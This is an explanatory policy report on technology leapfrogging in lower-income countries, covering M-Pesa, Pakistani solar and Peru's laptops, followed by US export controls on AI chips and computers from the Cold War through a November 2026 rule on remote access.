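Leapfrogging means adopting a newer technology without first building the older one it replaces. The standard example is mobile phones, which reached large numbers of Africans who had never had a landline because one mast serves everybody within range, while a landline company has to run a wire to every customer. Many people expect cheap hardware and open models to spread AI across lower-income markets in the same way. Whether that would weaken control over chips depends on what spreads, because a country can adopt a technology quickly without gaining any ability to produce it.

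### Mobile money without bank branches

Kenyans were sending each other money by phone before any company sold that service. They bought airtime in advance to pay for calls, and the networks let them transfer it to one another. Someone in Nairobi could send airtime to a relative in a village, who sold it to a neighbour for cash. *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016) describes M-Pesa, which the phone company Safaricom launched in March 2007, as a commercial version of this practice.

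An M-Pesa customer gives cash to an agent, typically a shopkeeper or petrol station working on commission, and receives the same amount as a balance on her phone. She sends it by text message, and the recipient exchanges it for cash at another agent. Safaricom holds customers' cash in trust accounts at a few commercial banks, so the service needs banks but not their branches. Kenya had about 1,000 cash machines when M-Pesa started. By 2014, Kenya had 110,000 agents, and 96% of households had at least one member who used mobile money.

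Light regulation helped M-Pesa spread. M-Pesa balances earned no interest and came with no loans, so Safaricom did not have to follow the rules for banks. Opening an M-Pesa account took minutes, while opening a bank account could take weeks. The banks lobbied the central bank to regulate M-Pesa as a bank, but failed. They then asked to use agents themselves, which the central bank allowed in 2010. A leapfrog has less to offer where the older system already works. In South Africa, two large phone companies closed their mobile money services because running costs were high and so many people already had bank accounts.

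Suri and Jack also tested whether M-Pesa made people less poor. They surveyed 3,000 households in 2008 and returned in four later rounds, the last in 2014. Comparing users with non-users could have misled them, since people whose incomes are rising may be more likely to sign up. They instead compared households by how many agents had opened nearby, using this equation:

y = α + βΔA + φX + γ + ε

Here y is a household's outcome in 2014, such as whether it lives in extreme poverty, and ΔA is the change between 2008 and 2010 in the number of agents within a kilometre. β is the effect of one extra agent. X is the age and sex of the household's head, γ is the effect of anything particular to the local area, and ε is the remaining variation.

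This works only if agents did not choose places where incomes were about to rise anyway. Suri and Jack argue that Safaricom had too many applications to pick locations carefully and, outside Nairobi, knew little about where applicants were. Older survey data also showed no sign that places that later gained many agents had been better off.

Each extra agent reduced the share of households in extreme poverty, meaning less than \$1.25 per person a day, by 0.7 percentage points. The average household gained 4.7 agents, so the total reduction was about 3.3 points. Suri and Jack applied this to roughly 5.9 million households, a figure that excludes Nairobi, the far north and an allowance for families they had lost track of. They estimated that 194,000 households, or 2% of all Kenyan households, were lifted out of extreme poverty. Each extra agent reduced extreme poverty by about 1.5 points among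 households headed by women and 0.6 points among those headed by men.

The estimate is less secure than its fame suggests. Outside Nairobi, 35% of the original households had dropped out of the study by 2014, although the poverty result held when Suri and Jack adjusted for this. The poverty figure also compares households' levels in 2014. When they measured the change in each household's consumption since 2008, they found no significant effect on average, only a gain for households headed by women.

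Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, object that the study ignores failed businesses, lost trade among existing shopkeepers, and debt. The first objection is fairly weak, because a household whose shop had failed by 2014 would still count in the average if the surveyors could find it. Lost trade is a more serious problem. If a woman with several M-Pesa agents nearby opens a stall and takes customers from a neighbour with none, the neighbour's loss makes M-Pesa's measured benefit larger. Borrowing can also raise a household's consumption for a while without making it richer. None of these objections casts doubt on how fast M-Pesa spread.

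### Solar panels in Pakistan

Pakistan imported about 7.6 gigawatts of solar panels in 2023, 16.4 in 2024 and 16.9 in 2025, according to The Friday Times' *Pakistan's Solar Boom Is Moving Faster Than Its Power Grid* (2026). It imported another 7.2 gigawatts from China in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other country except the Netherlands, which re-exports many of its panels. Households, farms, shops and factories bought most of Pakistan's panels, with little direction from the government.

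WRI, an environmental research institute, attributes Pakistan's solar boom to electricity prices rising 155% in three years while panel prices fell by nearly half. Chinese factories were making more panels than the world was buying, and Pakistan charged no duty or sales tax on imported panels until mid-2025. Imports have been uneven. Business Recorder's *Solar adoption* put them at \$11.8 million in December 2025, the lowest monthly total in about four years. Nearly 4 gigawatts arrived in the second half of that year, so the 2026 rate of about a gigawatt a month is a partial recovery.

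Nobody knows exactly how much solar capacity Pakistan has. Official figures cover only systems registered to sell power back to the grid, which totalled 6.8 gigawatts in September 2025. In pv magazine's *Pakistan’s installed PV capacity estimated above 27 GW* (2026), an analyst at the research group Renewables First put the real total at 27 to 33 gigawatts. The group later raised its estimate to 38 gigawatts as of June 2025, according to Ember's *The solarisation of Pakistan’s energy economy*, so the official count may miss four fifths of the country's solar capacity. Ember calculates that small solar systems produced 28% of Pakistan's electricity in the year to June 2025, up from 10% two years earlier.

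The panels reduced demand for grid power at midday but not after sunset, so the power companies now face a steep rise in demand every evening. They also have fixed costs, including payments to power stations that stand idle. When richer customers buy less from the grid, the companies must recover those costs from everyone else. The Payne Institute's *Pakistan's Solar Surge* cites a government estimate that customers selling solar power back to the grid had shifted \$563 million of costs onto others by December 2024. Higher prices give the remaining customers more reason to buy panels.

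The regulator responded in February 2026 with the *National Electric Power Regulatory Authority (Prosumer) Regulations, 2026*. Until then, a household that sent 100 units to the grid at noon could take 100 units back at night at no charge for the energy. Under the new system, called net billing, it pays the full retail price for the units it takes and, for the units it sends, receives only the average price that utilities pay for energy. If, for example, the retail price were 40 rupees and the purchase price 10, the household's bill for those units would rise from nothing to 3,000 rupees. Customers with existing contracts get a different rate until their contracts expire. Utilities must also refuse new systems once the solar capacity on a local transformer reaches 80% of the transformer's rating.

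In December, ten months after the rules came out, Lahore's utility was only then moving its solar users to net billing, according to Daily Pakistan's *Blow to Electricity Consumers as LESCO moves Solar Users From Net Metering* (2026). The regulator has also made small systems easier to connect by no longer requiring its prior approval for those of up to 25 kilowatts, as Dunya News' *Nepra eases approval process for small-scale solar connections* (2026) reported in August.

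Net billing applies only to power that crosses the meter, so it reduces what owners earn from selling electricity but not what they save by using their own. It also makes batteries more attractive. The rules don't apply to a farmer who runs a pump on off-grid panels. By the time the regulator acted, it could still control grid connections but no longer controlled generation.

### One Laptop per Child in Peru

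One Laptop per Child began in 2005 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where a team designed a tough, simple computer for children in poor countries. The team promised a \$100 laptop, but governments paid about \$200. Peru was the largest customer, with 902,000 laptops, and the price of each was more than two fifths of what the country spent per year on a primary school pupil.

Two randomised trials tested the programme in rural primary schools. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which covered 318 schools. After 15 months, schools in the programme had 1.18 computers per pupil, up from 0.12, but their pupils had learned no more than those in the control schools.

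*Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether laptops helped once teachers had had longer to learn how to use them. It used national exam results and enrolment records up to 2019 from another 531 schools, of which 296 had been randomly assigned to receive laptops from 2009. Pooled results from the second-grade exams rule out, with 95% confidence, an average gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics or 0.03 in reading, both of which would be very small. Some of the comparison schools also received laptops from 2011 onwards, which could have hidden part of a benefit, but they never averaged more than 0.4 laptops per pupil.

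The laptops did improve pupils' skill in using those laptops, by 0.40 standard deviations, but not their internet skills or general reasoning. The 2024 paper also found slightly fewer pupils finishing school on time, but that result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. *Laptops in the Long Run*, a later version, reports no significant effect on whether pupils finished school or entered university.

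Lack of equipment was not the main obstacle, since the government supplied solar panels to schools without electricity and each laptop came with about 200 books and 39 programs. But the laptops had no internet access, and many teachers did not get the week of training they were due. Teachers who were trained became no better at using computers, and lessons changed little. Cueto and colleagues contrast these results with a study of Peruvian schools that got internet access, where test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations after five years. That study was not a randomised trial, so the comparison is only suggestive. Software built for a particular subject has also done better than computers alone, especially when pupils used it in extra hours of teaching.

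### The supplier behind Africa's mobile networks

Africa's mobile leapfrog relied heavily on Chinese equipment. Huawei built about 70% of the continent's 4G networks, according to an estimate by the researcher Cobus van Staden in 256 Business News' *Chinese telecom solutions suit African pockets*. DW gives the same number as Huawei's share of network components, and KrASIA's *Huawei’s deep roots put Africa beyond reach of US crackdown* gives it as the share of base stations, the radio equipment on each mast. The figure is best treated as evidence that Huawei supplied well over half of the equipment.

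Price was a large part of the reason. In 2009 the Nigerian operator Airtel bought most of its equipment from the Swedish firm Ericsson. By 2016 half its equipment came from Huawei, according to a researcher quoted in Good Authority's *How Huawei could survive Trump*. Chinese state banks often lent money for such projects, quickly and with few conditions, though much of Huawei's African business had no direct link to those loans.

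In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so that anyone selling the company American goods, software or technology needed a licence. In 2020 the department also required licences for chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using American tools or software, then extended the requirement to almost any chip made with such tools or software. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American tools, so the rule cut Huawei off from TSMC.

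The 2019 listing stopped Google from putting Gmail, Maps, YouTube and its app store on new Huawei phones. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) wrote that this made the phones much less useful to millions of Africans, and Nyabiage reported in *Trade war between US and China follows Huawei to Africa* that Huawei's share of the African phone market was falling. Worldwide, however, Huawei held up well, shipping 240.6 million phones in 2019 and reaching its peak global share of 17% in March 2020, ten months after the listing. Buyers in China had little reason to switch brands, because Google's services were already blocked there.

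Huawei's phone business collapsed after the chip rule. Shipments in the last quarter of 2020 were 43% lower than a year earlier, according to The Express Tribune's *Huawei smartphone shipments plummet amid US sanctions* (2021). By the third quarter of 2021 it was selling 7 million phones a quarter, down from 50 million, and its global share was 2%, according to Axios' *Huawei sanctions snarled chip supply chains* (2021). These figures overstate the damage somewhat, because Huawei sold its cheaper brand, Honor, in November 2020. But Digitimes (2021) found that Huawei and Honor together shipped 38.7 million fewer phones in the second half of 2021 than in the second half of 2020.

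The chip rule crippled one supplier, but others using the same kinds of chips took over its customers, so people in poorer countries could still buy cheap phones. Transsion, another Chinese company, sells mainly in Africa and shipped almost 10 million more phones in 2021 than in 2020.

Huawei's African network business fared much better. The South African operator Rain launched a 5G network with Huawei equipment in July 2020. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei aims to lead Africa's 5G digital transformation* reported that South Africa's Telkom and Kenya's Safaricom later did the same, with Safaricom also using equipment from the Finnish firm Nokia. Using several suppliers protected an operator if sanctions tightened. Washington also tried persuasion. In May 2022, a senior US official said that African countries choosing Huawei were "giving up their sovereignty", according to NTU's *United States and China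 trade barbs over Huawei in Africa again*. The official was referring to alleged Chinese spying, which Beijing denies. Michael Joseph, then acting head of Safaricom, had already dismissed the American position in 2020, saying "We don't have that situation in Africa."

Contracts and launches show that operators stayed with Huawei, but not whether its network sales in these markets grew or shrank. The chip rule probably hurt networks less than phones. Every phone needs its own advanced processor, while one base station serves hundreds or thousands of people, so a stockpile of chips lasts much longer for networks. Networks also don't need Google's apps. African operators were outside American jurisdiction, and few did business with the US government.

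Huawei's experience is the closest precedent for using a chokepoint against a cheap supplier that poorer countries rely on. Like Huawei's phone business, a Chinese AI developer needs a continuing supply of advanced chips, in its case to train new models. Its published models are less exposed than even Huawei's networks were, because they need no spare parts or further deliveries. Chip controls could delay the company's next model while people in Kenya or Uganda kept using the last one. If the company fell far behind, they could switch to another developer's models, much as phone buyers could switch to Transsion.

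### Which parts of AI could leapfrog

M-Pesa and Pakistani solar both had a low cost per user, little need for older infrastructure, a working service around the device, and regulation that was permissive or late. The Peruvian laptops lacked such a service and were expensive for the school system. Three cases with known outcomes can't prove that all four conditions are necessary, but they suggest what to look for in AI.

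| Condition | M-Pesa | Solar in Pakistan | Laptops in Peru | Running AI models | Training frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost per user | Yes, on basic phones | Yes over time, but costly to install | No, about \$200 per pupil | Yes if hosted or small | No |
| Little need for older infrastructure | Yes, apart from banks to hold the cash | Mostly, with the grid as backup at night | Yes, with solar panels supplied | Partly, as most use needs the internet | No |
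| Working service around the device | Yes, the agents | Yes, installers and payments for spare power | No | Yes for chatbots, patchy for downloaded models | Only in a few countries |
| Permissive or late regulation | Yes | Yes, until 2026 | Yes | Mostly | No, for countries under chip controls |

Running AI models meets most of the conditions for leapfrogging. A hosted chatbot costs the user little or nothing, and the company behind it runs the hardware. The main gap is internet access, which already limits the use of AI in much of Africa. Downloaded models more often lack local support. Published weights can be as little use to a clinic or school as laptops are to a school without trained teachers, unless someone adapts the model to the local language, builds a usable program and keeps it running. Sunbird AI does some of this work in Uganda.

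Training a frontier model costs too much to spread the way phones, solar panels and cheap laptops did. At the cloud price Sastry and colleagues used, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about half a billion dollars. The hardware is also hard to buy in stages. A Pakistani farmer can buy one panel, use it straight away and add another next year, but buying a first hundred chips does not provide part of a frontier model. A large training cluster also needs tens of megawatts of steady electricity, from either a strong grid or its own power station. The United States restricted the chips while China was still trying to catch up, whereas Pakistan's regulator acted after the panels were installed.

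A government can still oversee a technology that its country adopts by leapfrogging. M-Pesa replaced informal trading in airtime with a service run by one company, whose records and trust accounts Kenyan officials could inspect. Hosted AI is similar, except that the company is usually foreign. Downloaded models are closer to solar power in Pakistan, where the authorities lost track of most of the new capacity. Pakistan can at least count imported panels, but customs offices do not record model downloads.

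Kenya and Pakistan also kept importing the equipment. Kenyans came to depend on mobile money without making base stations, and Pakistanis generated their own electricity with Chinese panels. In both cases, production stayed concentrated in a few places, much of it in China, even as millions of people began using the technology. Wider use of AI in lower-income markets would likewise leave the chokepoints in chipmaking in place.

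## Chip licences for third countries, from the 2025 tiers to the November 2026 rule

US rules meant to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese companies also bind buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, because American export law continues to apply to a chip after its first sale. The law can require a licence to ship a chip abroad, to send it on to another country, or to transfer it to someone else in the same country. It also covers chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because TSMC uses American tools. A Malaysian company may therefore need a US licence to sell Nvidia servers to another Malaysian company.

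Smuggling through third countries and renting chips abroad had weakened the rules on shipments to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to fix this by requiring licences for chip exports to almost every country. The Trump administration dropped that plan and in November 2026 introduced a narrower rule, which singles out five countries and any data centre that does a lot of work for Chinese companies.

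### The three tiers of January 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed that requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries.

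The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could buy chips without limit. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, where BIS would normally refuse a licence. Every other country was in the middle tier, including all low- and middle-income countries not under an embargo.

A middle-tier country could import chips with a combined score of 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed a security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. Large companies could also apply for a trusted status that exempted them from the cap. An American cloud company with that status could put up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. A company based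 in a middle-tier country had to qualify separately for each country where it wanted to install chips, and faced a fixed ceiling in each.

BIS argued that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips, and that even a trusted buyer in an allied country carried some risk of theft or diversion. It wanted the clusters that train the most advanced models to be in low-risk places. It also accepted that the world could not get the full benefit of AI unless some foreign buyers could buy chips in large quantities, and the exemptions were meant to allow this.

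The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models because BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since restricting its weights would achieve little when people could download something better. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open models improved.

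### What the limits mean in chips

Both rules set their limits in TPP, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840. Its score is the same for 8-bit numbers, because it performs twice as many operations a second on numbers half as long. The scores of a group of chips are added together, so the November 2026 threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,840).

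| Limit | TPP | H100s | Time those chips need for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 country cap, for three years | 790 million | 49,900 | 8 days |
| 2025 small-order exemption, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 7½ months |
| 2026 threshold for serving Chinese customers | 12 million | 760 | 17 months |

The last column assumes that the chips run at 30% of their top speed. It takes fewer newer chips to reach each limit. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, scores about 36,000, so around 330 of them reach the November threshold.

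The country cap would have been generous for most of Africa but tight for countries that were building quickly. India's public programme of 38,000 chips would have used about three quarters of the country's allowance if all of them had been H100s bought under the rule. The Malaysian capacity thought to serve Chinese customers could power about 550,000 H100s, 11 times the cap. Cassava's 3,000 chips for South Africa would have needed a licence if they had all arrived in one year, but not if the company had spread them over two.

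The cap would also have kept frontier training out of the middle tier. A leading model in 2026 takes perhaps 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations to train, which would take 50,000 H100s about three years. Only companies with trusted status could have built a larger cluster.

### Why the tiers never took effect

The tiers offended countries that considered themselves close US partners. Ten EU members were in the top tier and the other 17 were in the middle one, so a Polish company faced limits that a German company in the same single market did not. The European Commission protested, and Nvidia called the rule misguided.

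Some of the criticism concerned who would gain from the rule. SemiAnalysis headlined its article with the words "Microsoft Regulatory Capture". But it also reported that ByteDance had unrestricted access to chips abroad through cloud companies, which supported the case for acting. Experts in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* discussed whether SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, might supply buyers the United States turned away.

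Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to a law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS promised a replacement but did not formally rescind the rule for another 18 months. Some parts of the rule restated older guidance, so exporters could not be sure during that time which of those parts still applied.

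### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, and creates two new licence requirements.

One of them requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the reports are monthly.

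The other requirement applies to foreign data centres everywhere. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An operator that takes on such customers after buying its chips must also get a licence. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or face export restrictions. BIS will decide these applications case by case. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt because BIS considers them a less serious threat to national security.

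The new rule changes a position that BIS had held since 2009, when it advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export rules. BIS repeated that advice in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The rule does not reverse the advice outright, because it attaches the licence to the chip instead of the rental. The requirement therefore depends on what the supplier or operator knows about how the chip will be used.

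BIS could have acted earlier by attaching conditions to chip licences. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote in May that BIS had probably held back because officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. By November BIS was arguing that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train and run models for cyber-espionage, disinformation and weapons development. It also called the rule a logical extension of existing controls, since a Chinese company already needed a licence to buy the same chips in any country.

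The threshold is low enough to remove most of the computing power Chinese companies now rent abroad, if BIS enforces it and grants few licences. If all 117 of Malaysia's approved data centre projects served Chinese customers up to the limit, without links between sites, they would provide about 89,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's central estimate of the total that Chinese companies rent abroad is more than 11 times that.

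But the threshold is too high to stop an efficient training run. By DeepSeek's figures, 760 chips could complete V3's final training run in about five months. That many chips would not be enough to serve millions of users or run many experiments at once, but a patient developer could still use them to train a strong model and publish it.

### Effects in the five countries

Malaysia has attracted almost \$100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. On 18 November its trade minister told data centre operators to comply with the rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The same day he said he was seeking clarification from Washington and would notify the 117 projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged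 re-exports* (2026).

On 1 December Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said he would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by US companies go only to the United States, but would not bar Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). His refusal does not conflict with the two new licence requirements, which concern American technology going into data centres and do not oblige Malaysia to turn away Chinese chipmakers.

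Singapore has been more accommodating. Its prime minister offered to help the United States check how companies use their chips, and said that most chips recorded as sold to Singapore go on to other countries (CNA, *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*, 2026). He also said he was confident that Singapore could get the chips it needs (Yew, *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position*, 2026). Brazil said only that it was monitoring developments.

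Nvidia halted shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia within a week of the rule (The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026)). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article from 4 December, relays reports that Dell and Supermicro have told customers in the region that they cannot ship servers already on order. Banks have reportedly put loans for related projects on hold, and some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. MN Holdings, a Malaysian data centre stock, fell by as much as 19% during trading on 17 November (EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026)).

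SemiAnalysis counts \$12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to the news summary site AIAIAI.FYI (*SemiAnalysis*, 2026). The figure does not measure the cost to lawful buyers, because it combines delays with cancellations and presumably includes some business with the Chinese customers the rule is meant to exclude. It also covers barely two weeks, when hardly anyone could have obtained a licence.

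Some of the disruption goes beyond what the rule requires, since suppliers can still ship with a licence, or without one to American-owned buyers. Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply in late November, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). One executive told the Financial Times there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence (AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026)). A seller that faces heavy penalties and unclear instructions has good reason to stop shipping altogether. BIS issued the rule without prior public comment. A comment period might have exposed these problems earlier, though a long one would also have given smugglers time to stock up.

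### Whether BIS can enforce the rule

BIS expected its January 2026 rule on sales to China to add about 100 licence applications a year. The November rule could add more than that from Malaysia alone, many of them before the February deadline. BIS also has to apply a rule that, according to its own announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote (BIS, 2026). Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

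Foreign governments also lack information. Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that his officials could not enforce the controls without knowing which companies import the chips, and he asked Washington for their names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Fulcrum, a site that covers Southeast Asian affairs, describes the region's own export controls as inadequate. Malaysia's request suggests that part of the problem is easy to fix, since exporters know their direct customers and BIS could share those records.

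Finding out who uses the chips is harder. 760 H100s draw about one megawatt, compared with more than 25 megawatts for the 20,000-chip cluster that Sastry and colleagues treated as easy to detect. An inspector who finds the building still has to learn who the tenants are, who owns them and what they are running. The exemption for recommendation systems makes this harder, because a social media company could use the same chips to train a language model.

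BIS has made suppliers responsible for much of this checking by requiring them to investigate who owns their customers. It has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. Companies are easier to punish than governments, and Wong (2026) reported in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that the United States has already blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms. Nvidia's halt to shipments suggests that this kind of pressure can change behaviour before BIS inspects any data centres. Such pressure works less well against a shell company that expects to disappear before anyone investigates.

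The rule also leaves a gap inside the United States, where, as Nanos and colleagues point out, a Chinese company can legally build a data centre and use it from abroad. The Carnegie Endowment thinks that Chinese companies have mostly preferred other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own territory. They may reconsider now that the alternatives are closing.

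### The cost to lawful buyers

A licence requirement burdens honest buyers even when BIS approves every application. They pay for legal advice and may lose a loan while they wait for an answer. The burden is heaviest for small organisations, because the paperwork for one server may be almost as long as for a thousand. The Diffusion Rule exempted orders of up to 1,700 H100s a year. BIS's summary of the November rule mentions no such exemption, so an Indonesian university that wants one eight-chip server may need a licence.

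Defenders can reply that smugglers would use small orders to get around a licence. A hundred shell companies, each buying the 1,700 H100s that the 2025 exemption allowed, could have obtained 170,000 chips in a year. This is a good argument against an exemption as large as the one in 2025. It is much weaker against exempting a single server, because a hundred shell companies buying eight chips each would obtain only 800.

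They can also point out that the November rule is much narrower than the one it replaced, since Kenya, Nigeria, India and Poland no longer face the prospect of a cap. There is also evidence for singling out at least two of the five countries. Nanos and colleagues calculate from trade statistics that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of \$350,000 to \$450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called the rule an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

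Another complaint is that licensing favours American cloud companies. A Malaysian cloud company must now obtain a licence for each purchase of advanced chips, while Amazon or Microsoft can expand in Malaysia without one. Local customers can still rent computing power, but more of the revenue goes abroad, and those customers depend more on companies that the US government can order to cut them off. The 2025 rule gave American companies a similar advantage. A company with computing power equal to two million H100s could have placed the equivalent of 140,000 in a middle-tier country, nearly three times what all the buyers subject to that country's cap could import combined.

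The defence is that American companies are easier to investigate and punish, and that they face the same limit on Chinese customers at their foreign data centres. But nationality is a poor guide to the risk of diversion. The largest alleged smuggling case involves employees of Supermicro, an American company, and Nanos and colleagues believe that more chips reach China by re-export from the United States than from anywhere else. A trusted status open to any company that accepts inspections would address the risk more directly. Singapore is seeking something like this in its talks about "trusted access" for local companies (Gibson, 2026, *US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight*). Gibson also quotes the head of deVere, a financial advisory firm, who expects the first countries to reach an understanding with Washington to attract most of the next projects. That would favour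 governments with diplomatic influence over poorer ones without it.

Critics also warn that buyers who cannot rely on American chips will turn to Chinese ones. Huawei has few to sell them for now. If its output grows, buyers will be more likely to switch, because data centre owners plan years ahead and will remember that servers they had already ordered did not arrive. The United States is trying to make its own products easier to obtain. In March 2026 it invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

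Open models are a more immediate alternative, though a company in Jakarta waiting for a licence would still need data-centre chips to run one as large as Kimi K3. Open weights change who needs the licence. If Moonshot rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia to serve its customers, the data centre exceeds the threshold. If a Malaysian company downloads K3 and offers it on its own chips to its own customers, no Chinese company appears to be receiving computing power, so the threshold would not seem to apply. Moonshot earns less this way, but its model still reaches users on American hardware. The rule therefore gives Chinese developers with too few chips another reason to publish their weights.

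## Controls on computer exports, from the Cold War to the 2000s

The United States has restricted computer exports since the 1940s. By the 1990s, ordinary machines kept reaching the performance that the rules reserved for trusted buyers, which is much the same problem that controls on AI chips face now. Officials repeatedly raised the limit, and three researchers developed a test for whether a limit was still worth having.

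### The embargo and Soviet computing

In 1949 the United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members met in Paris, kept a common list of restricted goods, and could block one another's exports. Until the mid-1980s, nearly any computer sold to a communist country needed a licence, though how easily a buyer got one depended on politics at the time. Under President Ford, the American firm Control Data sold several large computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries. Presidents Carter and Reagan later cancelled several such sales, partly because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

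According to official accounts, the embargo had a considerable effect. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) wrote that CoCom's impact became clear when the Soviet bloc collapsed and outsiders saw the "woeful state" of its technology. In *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study for the US government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) called the controls on powerful computers "effective beyond reasonable expectations". They knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired such a computer.

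Neither statement shows how much of the Soviet lag the embargo caused. An effective embargo could explain a backward industry, but so could a Soviet system that was bad at making computers. Wolcott had written his doctorate on Soviet high-performance computing, and the study's account of it points mostly to domestic weaknesses. Soviet engineers had built machines with several processors since the early 1960s, largely because their factories could not make single processors as fast as Western ones. They tried many designs but produced few machines that met their users' needs. The most powerful one to go into series production, the ten-processor Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, had a peak speed of 94 million operations a second, compared with 160 million for the American Cray-1, which went on sale in 1976.

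Soviet planners also decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. This gave Soviet users a large stock of Western software but tied much of the industry to designs that were several years old when the copies appeared.

India, like the Soviet Union, had no strong chip industry, and the one Cray it was allowed to buy came with safeguards that kept Indian scientists from using it. Indian engineers responded by joining ordinary Western processors together. Their Param 8600, introduced in 1992, had 64 processors and a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations a second, 16 times that of the Soviet Elbrus-2. The comparison is rough, because the Param came several years later and used better chips. But it suggests that a country denied supercomputers could still build a respectable one if it could buy good components, which the Soviet Union mostly could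 not.

Around 1990, when Western processors became easier to obtain, Russian institutes also started building machines with them. The institute behind the Elbrus-2 soon stopped developing high-end computers, and Russian customers preferred imported workstations. The embargo therefore seems to have denied the Soviet Union the quickest remedy for a weakness it had largely caused itself. The evidence is insufficient to divide the blame more exactly.

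### A limit that doubled every year

By the 1980s personal computers were selling in the millions, so the United States lifted export controls on the first of them in January 1985 and then focused on the most powerful machines. Japan had also begun to make supercomputers, so the two governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate their exports. At first they controlled about ten machines by name. In 1991 they switched to a score measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

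The score was a predecessor of the TPP used for AI chips. It multiplied the speed of a computer's processors by 1/3 + *W*/96, where *W* was the length in bits of the numbers they worked on, so 64-bit operations counted in full and 32-bit operations as two thirds. Officials could calculate the score from the hardware's specifications without running any software.

CoCom dissolved in 1994. The looser Wassenaar Arrangement, under which no member can veto another's exports, replaced it in 1996. That year the United States sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports, much as it later did for AI chips. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, while countries such as Iran and Libya could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about the third tier, whose 50 countries included China, Russia, India and Israel.

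| Year announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
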